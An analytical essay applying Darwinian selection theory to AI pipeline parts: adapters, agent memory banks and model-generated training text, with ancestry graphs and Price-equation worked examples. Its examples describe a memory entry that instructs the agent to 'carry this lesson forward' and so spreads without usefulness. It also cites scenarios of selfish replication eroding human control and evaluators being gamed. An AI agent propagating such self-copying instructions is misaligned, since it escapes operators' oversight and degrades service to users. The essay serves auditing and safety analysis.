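# When adapters, memories and data fragments in AI pipelines form Darwinian populations

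## The three conditions for natural selection and the parts of an AI pipeline

Natural selection changes the make-up of a population when some members leave more descendants than others and the descendants resemble them. Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace described it in 1858 for plants and animals, but their description doesn't depend on flesh or genes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* recounts how theorists have since tried applying it to immune cells, cultural habits and even quantum mechanics.

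AI systems are a newer candidate for natural selection. Engineers now often build them as pipelines with many parts. An operator may attach a small file of extra weights to a large model. An agent, meaning a program that uses a model to carry out tasks over many steps, may keep notes for later jobs, and developers may train a new model partly on text that an older one wrote. People and programs copy, alter and delete these parts, here called fragments, without changing the rest of the system. If a collection of fragments has the features that let a population of organisms evolve, the fragments that are copied most will become common, even if they don't help the system.

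### Lewontin's conditions

The geneticist Richard Lewontin gave the most cited list of those features in 1970 and reworded it several times. His 1985 version, which the textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* quotes, has three conditions. One of Darwin's own examples, a population of wolves, illustrates each of them:

1. Variation: the members differ in their traits. Some wolves have longer legs than others.
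2. Heredity: offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals. Long-legged wolves tend to have long-legged pups.
3. Differences in reproduction: some variants leave more offspring than others. Long-legged wolves run faster, catch more prey, starve less often and so raise more pups.

When all three conditions hold, long legs spread through the population. If leg length instead depended only on how well a pup ate, the fast wolves would still raise more pups than the slow ones, but each generation would start out with the same legs as the last.

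The three conditions are looser than they may look, which matters for software. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith argues in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007) that heredity exists if parent and offspring are more alike than individuals picked at random from the two generations. Even an inexact copy, such as a paraphrase, can therefore inherit from its source. Variation can be deliberate, as when a language model rewrites a note for some purpose. Godfrey-Smith also treats the distinction between natural and artificial selection as theoretically unimportant, so an engineer who picks which adapters to keep is as much a source of selection as a hard winter is for wolves.

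Godfrey-Smith counts culling as part of evolution by natural selection, but not as sufficient for it. In his example, a disease kills individuals of type B more often than those of type A, so the proportions shift even though no individual has reproduced. Clearing stale notes out of an agent's memory is culling in this sense until the surviving notes give rise to new ones.

Lewontin called his conditions necessary and sufficient, which is slightly too strong. In one of Godfrey-Smith's cases, tall individuals have more offspring than short ones but also tend to have offspring shorter than themselves, and the two effects can cancel. In another, every individual splits into exactly two, but one type splits sooner and takes over, even though all individuals have the same number of offspring.

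The word "fitness" in the third condition is also ambiguous. Some theorists use it to mean a tendency to leave offspring, and others use it to mean the number of offspring actually left. The second sense is easier to apply to files and records, where a fragment's fitness is the number of descendants it leaves in the next generation. That number depends partly on luck, and biologists call change that comes from luck in copying "drift".

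### Darwinian populations, paradigm and marginal

A Darwinian population is a collection of things that can evolve by natural selection. The term comes from Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, and he meant it to cover far more than herds and species. Lewontin's conditions are the minimum a population must meet. Godfrey-Smith uses the term paradigm cases for populations that go well beyond this minimum, in which selection can build new and complex adaptations. A wide range of marginal cases falls between the two.

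The cells of a human body are a marginal case. They vary, they divide, and daughter cells resemble their mothers. But whether a cell's line continues into the next human generation depends mostly on whether the cell sits in the ovary or testis, and hardly at all on its own merit. Body cells also compete much less than their single-celled ancestors did, except in cancer. The philosopher Daniel Dennett discusses this example in his review in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011), a symposium on the book. He praises the refusal to look for an essence, and the view that some populations are more Darwinian than others.

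A population's place in the range depends on a set of graded features, including how faithful heredity is and how far success depends on a thing's own traits. *Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations* (2022) develops Godfrey-Smith's suggestion that competition over reproduction is a core feature. Whether something in an AI pipeline evolves will therefore seldom have a yes-or-no answer. A store of notes might meet Lewontin's minimum conditions and still be so noisy, or so dominated by luck, that selection has almost no effect on it.

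### Adapters

A language model's abilities reside in large matrices of numbers, its weights. Retraining all of them for a new job is expensive and produces a second model as big as the first. An adapter is a way round this. In the common kind, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, developers freeze a weight matrix W and train two thin matrices, B and A, beside it. For an input x the layer then computes

h = Wx + BAx.

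If W has d rows and k columns, B is d by r and A is r by k, where the rank r is far smaller than d or k. With a W of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 16, training adjusts about 131,000 numbers and leaves the 16.8 million in W unchanged. *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?* (Kliukovkin, 2026) reports that an adapter file takes up megabytes, while a full copy of the model would take gigabytes. In its census of 7,051 public adapters, the median rank was 16. *Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations* (2026) describes how a developer can combine two adapters by adding a weighted average of their products BA to the same base model.

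People do most of the copying. They download an adapter or a model, train it further, blend it with others and publish the result. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced this copying across 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public repository. One base model from IBM and its 146 derivatives there spanned five generations. Only two of the base model's eighteen direct children had children of their own.

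Quality presumably helps an adapter last. But in Kliukovkin's census 1% of the adapters drew 30% of the downloads, and a skew like that could also come from an early start or a familiar name. Users often have little else to go on. *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026) notes that limited documentation in public repositories makes it hard to choose which adapters to reuse. A downloaded copy leaves descendants only if somebody builds on it, and most people who download an adapter probably just run it.

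In some systems a program chooses which adapters to keep and copy. *Decomposing Evolutionary Mixture-of-LoRA Architectures* (Kumaresan, 2026) describes one built with sixteen adapters on a small language model. The program scores each adapter on held-out text, deletes the worst and replaces them with mutated clones of the best. The system therefore has variation, heredity and differences in reproduction by design.

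### Memory banks

A language model by itself carries nothing over between sessions, so developers give agents a memory bank, a store of written records called memory entries. An entry may hold a past task with the steps the agent took, or a lesson the agent drew from it. When a new task comes in, software searches the bank, usually for entries that resemble the task, and pastes the best matches into the model's input. After the task, the agent writes a new entry.

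This copying happens without human involvement. An entry retrieved by the search influences what the model does, and a record of what the model did becomes the next entry. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) traced errors through this process in AgentDriver, a driving agent. A faulty record retrieved as an example can spoil the current task, and if the agent stores the spoiled run, the error can pass to later tasks. How long an entry's lineage continues depends on how the search ranks entries, what the agent tends to carry over when it writes, and what the system deletes.

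### Training sets that contain model outputs

Developers once trained language models almost entirely on human writing. Many training sets now include text from earlier models, either because developers generate it on purpose, as synthetic data, or because they collect web pages that contain it. The data fragment here is a training example, or a phrase or pattern that recurs across examples.

A phrase in training data is copied indirectly. Training on it adjusts the model's weights so that the model is slightly more likely to produce the phrase. If the model later does so and someone publishes or stores the output, the next training set may include the phrase. This can happen without anyone noticing it. Which phrases survive depends on how readily the model produces them, what users ask for, what people repost and what the developers' filters remove.

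This loop is known to change text over generations. Kumaresan cites a finding by Alemohammad and colleagues (2023) that models trained on an earlier generation's outputs can lose diversity and fidelity, a condition they named "model autophagy disorder". But loss of diversity is weak evidence of selection, because rare phrases can disappear through drift alone when a finite sample happens to miss them.

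None of these fragments copies itself, but needing outside help to be copied doesn't prevent something from evolving. Genes also need help, because they depend on the machinery of the cell. Godfrey-Smith calls them "scaffolded" reproducers, as Burian (2010) explains in a review of *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*.

### Being copied and being useful

One can think of a fragment's usefulness as how much worse the system would do its job without it. This is different from the fragment's fitness, and biologists have long known that the corresponding quantities can differ in organisms. For example, some genes bias the formation of sperm or eggs so that they end up in more than their fair share, and these genes can spread without helping the animal that carries them.

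The same thing could happen in the memory bank of a customer-service agent that writes a "lessons" entry after every job, with the entries it retrieved for that job still in its input. One entry might read: "Refunds above 200 euros need a manager's signature." This is correct and saves money, but the search returns it only when a customer wants a large refund, and the agent then obeys it and writes its lesson about something else. Another entry might read: "Key lesson for every customer: restate the request in full before answering, and carry this lesson forward." Because it mentions every customer, the search returns it for almost any job. The model tends to follow instructions in its input, so it writes a version of the lesson into the new entry, even though the only effect on customers is that they get longer replies.

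The versions meet all three of Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. They differ slightly, and some lose the words about carrying the lesson forward. The agent writes those out again less often, so the versions that keep the words come to outnumber them.

The simplest model of selection gives an idea of the pace. If a share p of the entries belongs to type A, and entries of types A and B leave W_A and W_B descendants on average, then the share of A in the next round is

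p′ = pW_A / (pW_A + (1 − p)W_B).

The formula assumes perfect copies and rounds in which new entries replace all the old ones, which no real memory bank quite satisfies. As an illustration, suppose the "carry forward" notes start as 10% of the bank and each leaves twice as many descendants as any other entry. Their share rises to 18%, 31%, 47% and then 64% in four rounds. The calculation doesn't include usefulness, which can affect the outcome only through W, and only if the pipeline's rules connect the two.

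A count of copies explains everything that happened to such a note, so there is no need to say that the note acts in its own interest. Godfrey-Smith distrusts that way of talking even about genes, while Dennett defends it as an aid to thinking.

A designer could connect copying with usefulness, for instance by storing only the entries from jobs that went well. This works to the extent that the measure of success is accurate. In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao (2026) analysed a mathematical model in which an agent generates several variants of itself and keeps the one an evaluator scores highest. When the evaluator has the wrong target, generating more variants only brings the agent to the wrong behaviour sooner, while its measured performance keeps improving. In their model, selection on real outcomes can eventually correct the population, though perhaps slowly.

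### What a designer needs to know

Concern about evolving AI has so far focused on whole systems. The evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published *Evolvable AI* in April 2026. Its abstract distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which an open environment does the selecting and human control erodes. The three expect selfish replication, with cheating and parasitism, in ecosystem scenarios. The philosopher Maarten Boudry replied that they overstated how close AI is to a dangerous Darwinian regime. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answered that even breeding can go wrong, because breeders can test only a complex system's behaviour and will miss rare catastrophic failures.

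Much of that argument depends on forecasts. People who build pipelines can ask a narrower question, which is when a pipeline selects on its fragments and what its designer can change. They can check the answer against a pipeline as it stands today. Rana and Singh (2026) come near this question in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, where they list prompts, memories and adapters among the heritable parts of an agent and propose that auditors ask of any deployment, "Can this system become a lineage?"

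The answer to the second half will vary. Whoever runs a memory bank can decide whether the agent sees old notes while it writes new ones, how the search ranks them and when they expire. A developer who trains on web text controls the filters but not the text that other people's models add to the web. The author of a public adapter controls very little once the file is uploaded.

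## Finding the units and tracing their ancestry

Fitness is a count of descendants, so nobody can measure it in a pipeline before deciding what to count and which fragments descend from which. An auditor can do this in five steps:

1. Name the candidate unit, such as an adapter file, a memory entry or a recurring phrase.
2. Decide what counts as a new individual of that kind and what is only a change in an old one.
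3. Identify the new individual's parents.
4. Define a generation.
5. Draw the ancestry graph, with a dot for each individual and an arrow from each parent to each of its offspring.

Godfrey-Smith (2018) notes in *Individuals* that the people who worked out the mathematics of evolution mostly had humans and fruit flies in mind, which are easy to count. Plants, corals and lichens are harder to count, and biologists have puzzled over them since the late eighteenth century. Files and notes raise many of the same difficulties.

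### What counts as a new individual

In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith gives three marks of reproduction: a new individual comes into being, specific earlier individuals are its main cause, and those parents are broadly the same kind of thing as the offspring. Growth lacks the first because it only enlarges something that already exists. Something that appears without definite parents lacks the second, and waste products and artefacts lack the third. For instance, an agent's reply to a customer is an artefact of the adapter that shaped it, not the adapter's offspring.

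Growth is often hard to tell from reproduction. A grove of quaking aspen can have thousands of trunks that all grew from one root system. Strawberries send out runners that take root and form new plants, and the runners break easily. Because such plants are nearly identical genetically, some botanists count the whole set as one individual. In 1977 the ecologist Daniel Janzen went further and treated all the dandelions descended asexually from a single fertilisation as one scattered plant, "a very large tree with no investment in trunk".

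Godfrey-Smith objects that the same rule would mean bacteria don't reproduce, since a dividing bacterium usually makes a near-perfect copy of itself, yet bacteria evolve. He therefore counts each thing as an individual, even if it is a duplicate. He even counts a strawberry plant still attached to its runner, provided that such plants vary, pass on their differences and produce different numbers of further plants. By this standard, two identical adapter files are two individuals if people can alter and copy them separately. A mirror server that automatically repeats every change to the original is better treated as part of the same individual, because it can't vary independently.

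Something can also change so thoroughly that it looks new, as when an animal loses most of its cells during metamorphosis. Godfrey-Smith doesn't count this as reproduction of an evolutionarily important kind, because one "parent" can only ever have one "offspring". If nothing in a population multiplies, its members can differ in fitness only when some disappear without replacement, which shrinks the population. An engineer who trains an adapter further and overwrites the old file has put it through a metamorphosis. If the engineer saves the result under a new name and keeps the old file, there are two adapters, and the old one can become a parent again.

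The choice of unit matters because parts can have a different ancestry from the whole that carries them. Growers have propagated Pinot meunier, one of the champagne grapes, from cuttings for hundreds of years. Its outer cell layer has a mutation that the layers beneath lack, and each cutting includes all the layers. As Godfrey-Smith points out, an outer-layer cell in a French vine is therefore more closely related to the outer-layer cells of a vine in New Zealand than to the cell beneath it in the same plant. Similarly, when operators clone an agent that carries a billing adapter and a translation adapter, the clone receives both. Each adapter still has its own line of descent, so an auditor needs a separate ancestry graph for each kind of unit.

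### Copying by outside machinery, without shared matter

Godfrey-Smith also sorts reproducers by what carries out their reproduction. A bacterium is a simple reproducer because it contains its own reproductive machinery, though it takes energy and raw materials from outside. Collective reproducers, such as animals, consist of parts that can themselves reproduce. Scaffolded reproducers need something else to copy them. The copying can be part of a larger unit's reproduction, as when a dividing cell copies its chromosomes, or separate from it, as when a cell makes new viruses.

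Fragments in AI pipelines are scaffolded, meaning that something else copies them, and this happens in two ways. Cloning an agent copies its adapters, whereas a memory entry gains descendants one at a time, as the agent writes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) remarks that people who use a photocopier care about the text and not the machine, even though the machine does all the copying. But an auditor of an AI pipeline has to care about the copying machinery, because its rules largely determine which fragments are copied.

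Digital copying also transfers no material from parent to offspring. Downloading an adapter sets the bits on one disk into the same pattern as those on another. Godfrey-Smith calls this kind of copying formal reproduction and finds a few cases in nature. For example, a retrovirus such as HIV causes the infected cell to write the viral sequence into the cell's own DNA. The cell later transcribes the sequence back into RNA and builds new virus particles from its own materials. Apart from accidental recycling, the new particles contain no material from the old one.

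Prions, the misfolded proteins behind mad cow disease, transmit much less. A prion makes an existing protein with the same amino acid sequence take on the prion's abnormal fold. Godfrey-Smith considers this a very dubious case of reproduction because it comes so close to reshaping something that already existed.

A download resembles the retrovirus. A script that adds the same warning to every note in a memory bank is more like the prion, since it spreads a single feature without creating new notes. In such a case it often helps to go back to the first step and pick a smaller unit, here the warning itself. The warning has reproduced even though the notes haven't, because there are now hundreds of copies of it from one original. If the agent then copies the warning from old notes into new ones, those copies will start a longer lineage.

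In 2000, the philosopher of biology James Griesemer defined reproduction more strictly, as multiplication with "material overlap", in which parents supply parts of themselves to offspring that can then develop. He wanted to keep physical causes in view, arguing that a theory based only on information passing from copy to copy might not explain how one living thing gives rise to another. Taken literally, his requirement means that digital files do not reproduce.

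Godfrey-Smith replied that retroviruses clearly evolve and reliably pass small variations from parent to offspring, so shared matter can't be a general requirement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Griesemer answered that Godfrey-Smith had over-interpreted him and that his own main concern was that parents cause their progeny.

*Are synthetic genomes parts of a genetic lineage?* discusses yeast chromosomes that biologists built after a natural model, a close parallel to digital copying. It concludes that synthetic genomes can't be parts of the lineage they were modelled on. If that is right, a downloaded adapter may not belong to its original's lineage either, at least where "lineage" means a chain of physical parts. Selection doesn't need such a chain, since it is enough that a change in the original would have appeared in the copy.

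Griesemer's concern with causes still matters because resemblance alone is poor evidence of descent. Two agents can write the same obvious lesson without either having seen the other's. Some philosophers have proposed counting any structure that reappears in each generation, whatever the cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this too liberal, since it would be difficult to predict how a population will change without knowing what its members transmit. In a pipeline, one can often test parentage directly by removing or altering the supposed parent, running the step again and checking whether the offspring changes.

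### Generations, and parents that are hard to find

When people copy a file directly, each copy begins a new generation. For animals and plants, biologists often look for a bottleneck, where the life cycle narrows to a single cell and growth starts again. Godfrey-Smith finds bottlenecks useful for collective reproducers but not for scaffolded ones. Griesemer's *Reproduction in Complex Life Cycles* (2022) tries to extend the idea by using scaffolding to locate the bottlenecks in life cycles with several stages.

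Ferns show why a generation may have to include more than one stage. The familiar leafy plant releases spores, and each spore can grow into a small, flat plant that looks nothing like its parent. The sex cells of these small plants fuse and grow into the leafy form again. A phrase in training data alternates in a similar way, because the text changes a model's weights and the weights later produce text. The text and the weights do not resemble each other, so it makes sense to count a generation from text to text. The parents are still hard to identify, because thousands of earlier occurrences may have shifted the weights together, and no single one may have mattered much. Often an auditor can show only that one group of occurrences gave rise to a later group.

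For adapters and notes, the pipeline's own records can supply most of the graph if they include each fragment's identifier, its creation time and the identifiers of everything used to make it. Those inputs are only candidate parents, because a note may have been in the model's input without affecting what the model wrote. The auditor should therefore run the removal test on at least a sample of them.

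A merged adapter has several parents, which is no obstacle in itself. Sex even makes reproduction easier to recognise, as Godfrey-Smith observes, because an offspring can't be a mere continuation of both its parents. If an engineer averages three adapters in the proportions 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the new adapter adds

0.6 B₁A₁ + 0.3 B₂A₂ + 0.1 B₃A₃

to the base model's weights, and the graph gets three arrows with those numbers as labels. The labels are only a first guess at influence. An adapter whose product BA is ten times as large as the others' can dominate the merge with a share of 0.1. Leaving out each adapter in turn and comparing the results gives a better estimate. Loading the three side by side without averaging them creates no new adapter, and so no offspring.

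The ancestry of a summary is harder to trace. Suppose an agent condenses ten notes into one and deletes the originals. The summary is new, but whether it has parents depends on how the agent wrote it. If it repeats two of the notes almost word for word and ignores the rest, those two are the parents. If the agent drew a general conclusion from all ten, the summary may have no specific parent. Melvin, in *Regime interiority and the structural conditions for natural selection*, reports Godfrey-Smith's similar view of human culture, that clear lines of descent fade, and eventually vanish, when people combine what they have learned in more elaborate ways.

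Because a language model's output can vary from run to run, the auditor applying the removal test has to produce the summary several times with each note and several times without it. When two notes have the same content, dropping either one may change nothing, even though dropping both removes the point from the summary. If no note or small group of notes makes a visible difference, the auditor should enter the summary in the graph as an individual without parents. Single sentences in it may still have clear ancestors, which the auditor can trace instead.

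### Is gradient descent selection inside a network?

Training strengthens some parts of a neural network and leaves others nearly idle, which looks a little like competition. If this counted as natural selection, every trained model would contain a Darwinian population of neurons or weights, even if no one copied the model.

In the usual method, gradient descent, the software calculates how the network's error C changes with each weight w and moves the weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

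w_new = w − γ dC/dw,

where γ sets the size of the step. It repeats this many times over the training data.

Several theories of the brain do treat learning as selection. Erden and Faltings (2025), in *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation*, list a number of them, including Gerald Edelman's theory of selection among groups of neurons. For artificial networks, Shah and Khan (2026), in *Pruning as Evolution*, offer a model of this type to explain why so many neurons in a trained network turn out to be dispensable. They give each neuron i a "population mass" pᵢ that multiplies its weights. Gradient descent trains the weights as usual, while the masses follow the replicator equation, a standard description of selection:

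dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ(φᵢ − φ̄).

Here φᵢ is the neuron's fitness, which measures how strongly the error responds to the neuron's mass, minus a small penalty for size, and φ̄ is the average fitness across neurons, weighted by mass. A neuron gains mass when its fitness is above average and loses mass when it is below. Shah and Khan call a neuron extinct when its mass decays towards zero.

They tried this on a small network that recognises handwritten digits, with 768 removable neurons and a single random seed. The full network classified about 98% of the test images correctly. Removing the 35% of neurons with the least mass lowered this to about 95.5%, and removing half lowered it to between 88% and 89%. The experiment is much weaker as evidence of extinction, because every neuron started with a mass of 1 and none had fallen below 0.6 by the end of training, so Shah and Khan had to choose the cut-off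 themselves.

Their model also contains no parents. In biology, pᵢ is the number or share of individuals of type i, and it rises because those individuals have offspring. In the network, pᵢ is the mass of a single neuron, which sets how much influence that neuron has, and increasing it creates no new neurons. One version of the model includes "mutation", but this term only pulls all the masses towards the same small value, and no neuron makes an inexact copy of another. The equation may still describe how influence shifts during training, but it could equally describe money moving between a fixed set of investment funds, which don't reproduce.

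One could instead call each weight the parent of its own next value. Then every weight has exactly one offspring at every step, so all the fitnesses are equal and selection cannot occur. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Lewontin's distinction between transformational evolution, in which a collection changes because its members change, and variational evolution, in which it changes because some kinds of member become more common than others. Gradient descent is transformational because it changes the existing weights, so this is another case of metamorphosis.

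Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, places evolution at the level of whole trained models, which people copy, modify, turn into successors or abandon. He calls gradient descent within a training run "developmental optimisation". A fine-tuned model easily passes the parentage test, since it is a new file with an identifiable source that can have many other offspring. But Dalla Riva also counts a model as a descendant if it inherits a training recipe or a dataset. In those cases it is doubtful that the older model is the parent, and the recipe or dataset may be the better unit. His population theory is conditional on assumptions that he thinks are more plausible for small laboratory populations than for commercial models.

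Selection can take place inside a developing individual, so calling training "development" doesn't settle the dispute. In the immune system, B cells that recognise an invader multiply and mutate, and their antibodies come to bind it more tightly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that this has all the characteristics of a selection process, even though the results are lost when the organism dies. The relevant difference is that artificial neurons don't divide.

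Erden and Faltings compare machine learning at length with twentieth-century evolutionary theory. Both involve slow improvement by small steps, which can get stuck at a solution that is only locally the best. But they warn against matching populations, organisms and genotypes one by one with parts of machine learning, and they describe gradient descent as a method that isn't based on populations. Their comparison therefore doesn't support the idea that neurons or weights have offspring.

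Ordinary gradient descent isn't natural selection on neurons or weights. That changes if the training program copies parts. For example, replacing a useless neuron with a slightly altered copy of a useful one would create parents and offspring inside the network. Kumaresan's system does this with whole adapters. Gradient descent can also be part of how something else is copied, such as a phrase that passes from training data into the weights and out again.

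### Fragments that persist without offspring

Many fragments never reproduce and only persist while others disappear. Whether this can count as natural selection is disputed. The biologist Leigh Van Valen and, more recently, philosophers such as Pierrick Bourrat have argued that differences in persistence can be enough, while Godfrey-Smith's paradigm cases all involve reproduction. Either way, selection can achieve much less through persistence alone than through reproduction.

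Suppose a memory bank holds 100 checklists and 100 anecdotes, and a monthly clean-up keeps 90% of the checklists but only 60% of the anecdotes. After five months, about 59 checklists and 8 anecdotes remain. Checklists have grown from 50% to 88% of the bank, but the bank has lost two-thirds of its entries and will eventually be empty.

Most real banks take in new entries. If the agent adds c notes of a given type each month and the clean-up keeps a share s of the old ones, the number of notes of that type levels off at c/(1 − s), where additions equal losses. With the same c for both types, the bank ends up with 10c checklists and 2.5c anecdotes, so 80% of its notes are checklists. Next year's checklists are no better than this year's, because the agent writes them from scratch, uninfluenced by the surviving notes.

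Thomas, Hamant and colleagues (2026), in *Selection for Function, Persistence, and Darwinian Evolution*, discuss processes of this type in tumours, microbial communities and the chemistry that preceded life. They attribute improvement in such systems to the repeated filtering of newly formed configurations, and they insist that persistence is not heredity. Filtering can achieve a good deal if the supply is large and the filter strict, but it can't build on earlier successes. If a very good note needs five features, and each occurs independently in one note out of a hundred, all five will occur together in only one note out of ten billion. A lineage can acquire the features one at a time and keep those it already has.

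Persistence can also lead to reproduction. Once an agent uses stored notes as models for new ones, the stored notes become parents, and those that last longest have the most opportunities to produce offspring. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports simulations in which Bourrat began with populations that had no heredity and allowed small random changes in how faithfully offspring inherited their parents' traits. The populations tended to evolve towards replication.

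The criteria lead to these verdicts:

| Case | New individual? | Parents | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloaded adapter | Yes | The file someone copied | Reproduction |
| Adapter trained further and saved over the old file | No | None | Change in one individual |
| Merged adapter | Yes | Every adapter that affects the result | Reproduction with several parents |
| Summary of ten notes | Yes | The notes whose removal changes it, if any | Reproduction only if there are such notes |
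| Same warning added to every note | Not a new note, but a new copy of the warning | The original warning | Reproduction of the warning only |
| Phrase that returns through training | Yes | A group of earlier occurrences | Marginal |
| Neurons and weights under gradient descent | No | None | No selection |
| Model fine-tuned from a base model and saved separately | Yes | The base model | Reproduction |
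| Note that stays in the bank uncopied | No | None | Persistence only |

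## Measuring heredity, variation and differences in copying

An ancestry graph lets an auditor count each fragment's descendants and compare them with their parents. From these counts and comparisons, the auditor can work out whether a trait is spreading, how much of the change is due to selection, and how likely the same result would be by chance.

### Five graded features

O'Connor (2012), in *Peter Godfrey-Smith, Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, lists five of Godfrey-Smith's graded features. An auditor can measure a counterpart of each in a pipeline.

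| Feature | What a high value means | Measurement in a pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity of heredity (H) | Offspring closely resemble their parents | The share of carriers' descendants that have the trait, minus the share of other fragments' descendants that have it |
| Abundance of variation (V) | Members of the population differ a lot | The average difference between two fragments picked at random |
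| Smoothness of the fitness landscape (C) | A small change in a fragment makes a small change in its number of descendants | Make small edits to copies of a fragment, run the pipeline and compare their numbers of descendants |
| Competition (α) | One fragment's descendants come at the expense of another's | Add some popular fragments and see how much less often the pipeline copies the rest |
| Dependence on intrinsic traits (S) | Success depends on a fragment's content and not on its circumstances | Insert identical copies at different times and places and see how much their numbers of descendants differ |

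A "fitness landscape" is a map on which every possible version of a fragment has a location, and the height there is its fitness. O'Connor uses it to show that two populations could have the same average for C even though selection would work very differently in them. One might have a moderately bumpy landscape throughout, while the other's is flat in one half and jagged in the other. Godfrey-Smith responds to such worries by falling back on rough scores of high, intermediate and low, but O'Connor points out that these don't separate the two populations either.

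Heredity is also hard to measure as a whole, because a note's descendants may keep its tone but lose its numbers. An auditor can avoid much of this difficulty by measuring one trait at a time.

### The Price equation

In the early 1970s, George Price published an equation that splits the change in a trait's average into the part due to selection and the part due to everything else. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives it in a few lines.

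Let entry i make up a share qᵢ of the old generation, have a trait value zᵢ and leave wᵢ descendants. The trait can be anything measurable, such as a note's length. For a phrase, z is 1 if the note contains it and 0 if it doesn't. Write w̄ and z̄ for the averages of w and z. The share of the new generation that descends from entry i is then

qᵢ′ = qᵢwᵢ/w̄.

This share concerns ancestry only, so it includes descendants that have lost the trait. If a descendant has several parents, each parent gets a fraction of it, like the 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 of a merged adapter. Let zᵢ′ be the average trait value among the descendants of entry i, and let Δzᵢ = zᵢ′ − zᵢ. The change in the population's average is

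Δz̄ = Σqᵢ′zᵢ′ − Σqᵢzᵢ.

Replacing zᵢ′ with zᵢ + Δzᵢ and collecting terms gives

Δz̄ = Σ(qᵢ′ − qᵢ)zᵢ + Σqᵢ′Δzᵢ.

Putting in the formula for qᵢ′ turns this into the usual form of the Price equation:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄.

The covariance Cov(w, z) is the average of wz minus the product of the averages of w and z. It is positive when entries with high trait values tend to leave more descendants, and dividing it by w̄ gives the selection term. E(wΔz) is the average of w times the change from parent to offspring, so parents with more descendants count for more. Dividing it by w̄ gives the transmission term, which covers everything outside selection, such as a careless paraphrase or an operator's edit.

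The equation is always true because its derivation is only algebra, and critics have called it empty for that reason. Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues compared it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice that to win you must score one goal more than your opponent. Frank replies that much of mathematics consists of rewriting things in equivalent forms, and that this form is valuable for the separation it makes.

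The critics' point still limits what an auditor can do with the equation. It describes one step between two generations and predicts later steps only with added assumptions about w and Δz. It also holds for any two collections with arrows drawn between them, even arbitrary ones. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) applies it to both natural selection and learning algorithms, although a network's weights have no offspring under gradient descent. A positive selection term is therefore weak evidence of Darwinian selection until the auditor has established which items are the parents of which.

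### A worked example

Suppose a memory bank holds 1,000 notes, and 200 of them contain the words "carry this lesson forward". Over one generation, these 200 carriers leave an average of 1.5 descendants each, and the other notes leave 0.9. The agent paraphrases as it writes, so a carrier's descendant keeps the words with probability 0.9. Descendants of the other notes never acquire them.

The carriers leave 300 descendants, 270 of which keep the words, and the other notes leave 720. The new generation therefore has 1,020 notes, and the share of carriers has risen from 0.20 to 270/1,020, or 0.265. The Price equation splits this rise of 0.065 into two parts:

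- Selection: carriers made up 0.200 of the old generation but are the parents of 300/1,020, or 0.294, of the new one. The selection term is +0.094.
- Transmission: 30 of the 1,020 new notes have a carrier as parent but have lost the words. The transmission term is −0.029.

For a yes-or-no trait carried by a share p of the notes, the covariance is p(1 − p) times the difference in average descendants between notes with and without the trait. Here the covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.096, and dividing by the average of 1.02 descendants gives 0.094 again. The factor p(1 − p) measures variation, and is largest when half the notes carry the trait and zero when all or none do.

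The philosopher Samir Okasha prefers to divide the same change differently, leaving the weighting by descendants out of the transmission term, which in this example gives +0.085 and −0.020. Godfrey-Smith sees no principled reason to choose between the two versions, because each mixes fitness with inheritance in one of its terms. But Price's version has a practical advantage. Okasha's needs a value of Δz for every note, including those that nobody copied, and *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change* points out that it is unclear what value to give a parent without offspring. Price's version avoids this problem because it gives those notes a weight of zero.

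To look further ahead, assume that the numbers stay the same in every generation. The earlier formula for the next share then needs only one more factor, the probability f that a carrier's descendant keeps the trait. With carriers as type A and other notes as type B, it becomes

p′ = f pW_A / (pW_A + (1 − p)W_B).

The words spread from 1% of the bank to 7% after five generations, 33% after ten and 73% after twenty. They settle at 75%, where the selection term is +0.083 and the transmission term is −0.083. Carriers still leave more descendants than other notes, but paraphrasing removes the words as fast as selection spreads them.

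The assumption of constant numbers is weakest late in this process. If the search returns only five notes per job and most notes in the bank are carriers, the carriers will mainly displace one another, and their advantage may shrink well before 75%.

Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection*, treats many biological problems as balances of this kind. He starts from the biologist George Williams's definition of a gene as hereditary information on which selection acts several or many times faster than the information changes by itself. Frank found that the ratio of these two rates shifts as the population evolves, so it isn't a fixed property of a gene. In the memory bank, the selection term is 4(1 − p) times as large as the transmission term, so the ratio is near 4 when carriers are rare and falls to 1 at the balance point.

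### How faithful copying has to be

While carriers are rare, their number multiplies by 1.5f in each generation and the number of other notes by 0.9. The words can spread only if 1.5f is greater than 0.9, which means that f must exceed

0.9/1.5 = 0.6.

Below this fidelity the words disappear, even though notes that contain them leave two-thirds more descendants than the rest. In general, a trait persists only if f exceeds W_B/W_A, so a trait with a small advantage must be copied very faithfully. If its carriers leave only 5% more descendants than other notes, f has to be above 0.95.

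The share at which the words settle is (fW_A − W_B)/(W_A − W_B). With the numbers of the example it falls steadily as copying gets worse:

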